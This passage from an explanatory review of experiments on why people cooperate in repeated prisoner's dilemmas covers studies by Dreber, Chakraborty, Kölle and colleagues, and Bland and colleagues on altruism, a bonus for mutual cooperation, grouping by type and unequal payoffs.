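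An objective that puts a weight of 1 on a player's own payoff and 0.22 on the other player's fits behaviour fairly well at a ratio of 1.5 but predicts too much cooperation at a ratio of 4. Its two best strategies there are to cooperate unconditionally or to retaliate only after three defections in a row, and only 15% of players used either. The estimate of 0.22 therefore describes one treatment and is not a stable measure of how much people value each other's payoffs.

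In a questionnaire, at least three quarters of participants rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the other player. Dreber and colleagues caution that their tests cover only simple social motives and do not rule out reciprocity or concern about other people's intentions.

### A bonus for mutual cooperation

In a game with a known last round, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in that round. Chakraborty used this in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* to separate selfish from social cooperation. In the main experiment, 90 students played eight games of five rounds each. The first-round payoffs (R, S, T, P) were 2,000, 200, 2,600 and 1,200 points, and all payoffs shrank by a constant factor each round.

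| Payoffs multiplied each round by | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 41% | 12% |
| 1/4 | 27% | 23% |

Selfish players may cooperate at first to keep their partner cooperating, and this becomes less worthwhile when later payoffs shrink faster. But selfishness doesn't explain why players cooperated more in the last round when payoffs had shrunk more. Altruism with weights (1, θ) doesn't explain it either, because multiplying both players' payoffs by the same factor doesn't change which action an altruist prefers.

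A fixed bonus for mutual cooperation explains it, because the bonus becomes more important as the other payoffs shrink. Chakraborty estimates the bonus at roughly 300 points, about half the 600 points a player gains by defecting against a cooperator in the first round. By the fifth round, that gain has fallen to about 190 points if the other payoffs are multiplied by 3/4 each round, and to 2.3 points if they are multiplied by 1/4.

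Chakraborty calls people who value this bonus "efficiency-seeking". Across several versions of the statistical model, 36–45% of participants are efficiency-seeking, 40–49% are selfish and 6–20% are altruistic. Another 1–4% value cooperating for its own sake, whatever the other player does.

An efficiency-seeking player in this sense gets a bonus only if both players cooperate, and therefore defects against a defector. An efficiency-minded player, with weights (1, 1), would instead cooperate with a defector in the first round, because doing so raises the joint payoff from 2,400 to 2,800 points. The efficiency-minded objective is closer to Chakraborty's altruistic type, which gives the other player's payoff a weight between 0 and 1. The bonus could also reflect a taste for fairness, since mutual cooperation is efficient and gives both players equal payoffs.

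The results are also evidence against the idea that players are selfish but make random mistakes. When payoffs shrank by a factor of 1/4 and both players had cooperated in round 4, they cooperated 93% of the time in round 5, the last round. The estimated model of a selfish player who makes random mistakes predicts only 15%. However, defecting against a cooperator in the last round would have earned less than one Canadian cent, so even a very weak social motive could have been enough to sustain cooperation.

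### Grouping people by type

Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, argue that studies like that of Dreber and colleagues can miss social motives because people's choices depend on whom they play with. A selfish person may cooperate for strategic reasons, and a person who wants to cooperate may stop when playing with defectors. Kölle and colleagues therefore grouped people with similar motives and compared the groups.

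The 1,074 participants first played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player earned €15 if both cooperated and €10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €25 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each person decided what to do if the other player cooperated and what to do if the other player defected. The researchers classified the 44% who chose to cooperate with a cooperator as prosocial and everyone else as selfish.

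The answers also show which motives are plausible. The game is a donation game with b = 15 and c = 10, plus 10 euros for each player. Someone who puts weight 1 on their own payoff and θ on the other player's should cooperate if θ is above 2/3, whatever the other player does. Only 4% of participants chose to cooperate whatever the other player did, while 40% chose to cooperate only with a cooperator. No weighted sum of the two payoffs produces this conditional preference in a donation game. Fehr and Schmidt's utility does if β is above 0.4, and so do reciprocity and a large enough bonus for mutual cooperation.

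Participants then played 20 repeated games, each with a new partner from their group, which usually had ten people. In the main experiment, they knew how their group was composed. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.6, below the minimum of 0.67 that selfish players would need to sustain cooperation. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of each game in the main experiment and two further ones.

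| Experiment | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability 0.6, composition known | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| Continuation probability 0.6, composition not announced | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| Continuation probability 0.8, composition known | 85% | 67% | 40% |

Prosocial groups cooperated about as much whether or not they were told who was in their group, so the announcement can't explain the difference between prosocial and selfish groups. That difference was large at a continuation probability of 0.8, which shows that social motives can matter even when selfish players could sustain cooperation. Selfish groups also cooperated more at 0.8 than at 0.6, as one would expect if self-interest plays a part too.

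Few prosocial people cooperated unconditionally. In the main experiment, tit-for-tat accounted for an estimated 40% of strategies in prosocial groups and always-cooperate for only 9%. In selfish groups, 70% of strategies were always-defect.

Participants whom Kölle and colleagues classified as prosocial were more agreeable and more willing to follow an arbitrary rule at a small cost to themselves, but did not score higher on an intelligence test. The prosocial label may therefore cover cooperation out of respect for norms as well as concern for payoffs.

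### Why the findings differ

The dictator game and the conditional choice measure different things. Giving money in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot respond, resembles unconditional altruism, which few people showed in the study by Kölle and colleagues. Far more people were willing to return cooperation. Giving in the dictator game may therefore poorly predict how someone will treat a partner who cooperates.

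Cooperation also depends on who plays with whom. In the mixed groups of the main experiment, first-round cooperation started at 47% but averaged 29% over the last ten games, compared with 66% in prosocial groups. If prosocial people start defecting when they meet too many defectors, they become harder to distinguish from selfish people, which could hide a relationship between motives and cooperation in experiments with random partners.

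The payoff table itself can also make mutual cooperation unequal. In *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) studied this in an experiment with 770 participants. In one treatment, mutual cooperation paid one player 9 points and the other 6. In a comparison treatment, it paid both players 6, so the disadvantaged player had the same monetary reason to cooperate in both. With a continuation probability of 0.8, people cooperated in the first round 32% of the time when payoffs were unequal and 34% when they were equal.

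This result is hard to explain if people refuse extortion because they dislike earning less than their opponent. Against the strong extortioner, an α above 1/2 makes refusal worthwhile. In the unequal game, a disadvantaged player with β = 0 can sustain cooperation through grim trigger only if the continuation probability is at least (4 + 3α)/7, which exceeds 0.8 once α is above about 0.53. If a dislike this strong were common, cooperation should have been clearly lower in the unequal treatment.

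People may instead object to how an opponent treats them. An extortioner earns more than the other player by defecting against someone who cooperates. When both players cooperate in the unequal game, neither mistreats the other, and the payoff table determines who earns more. The swap test described earlier draws the same distinction.

Bland and colleagues also gave participants a modified dictator game, in which they chose between various equal splits and keeping 20 points while another person got nothing. People who showed more concern for others in this task were less likely to defect in the repeated game, whether or not mutual cooperation gave both players the same payoff. The task measures the parameter β, which in theory also makes cooperation easier to sustain.
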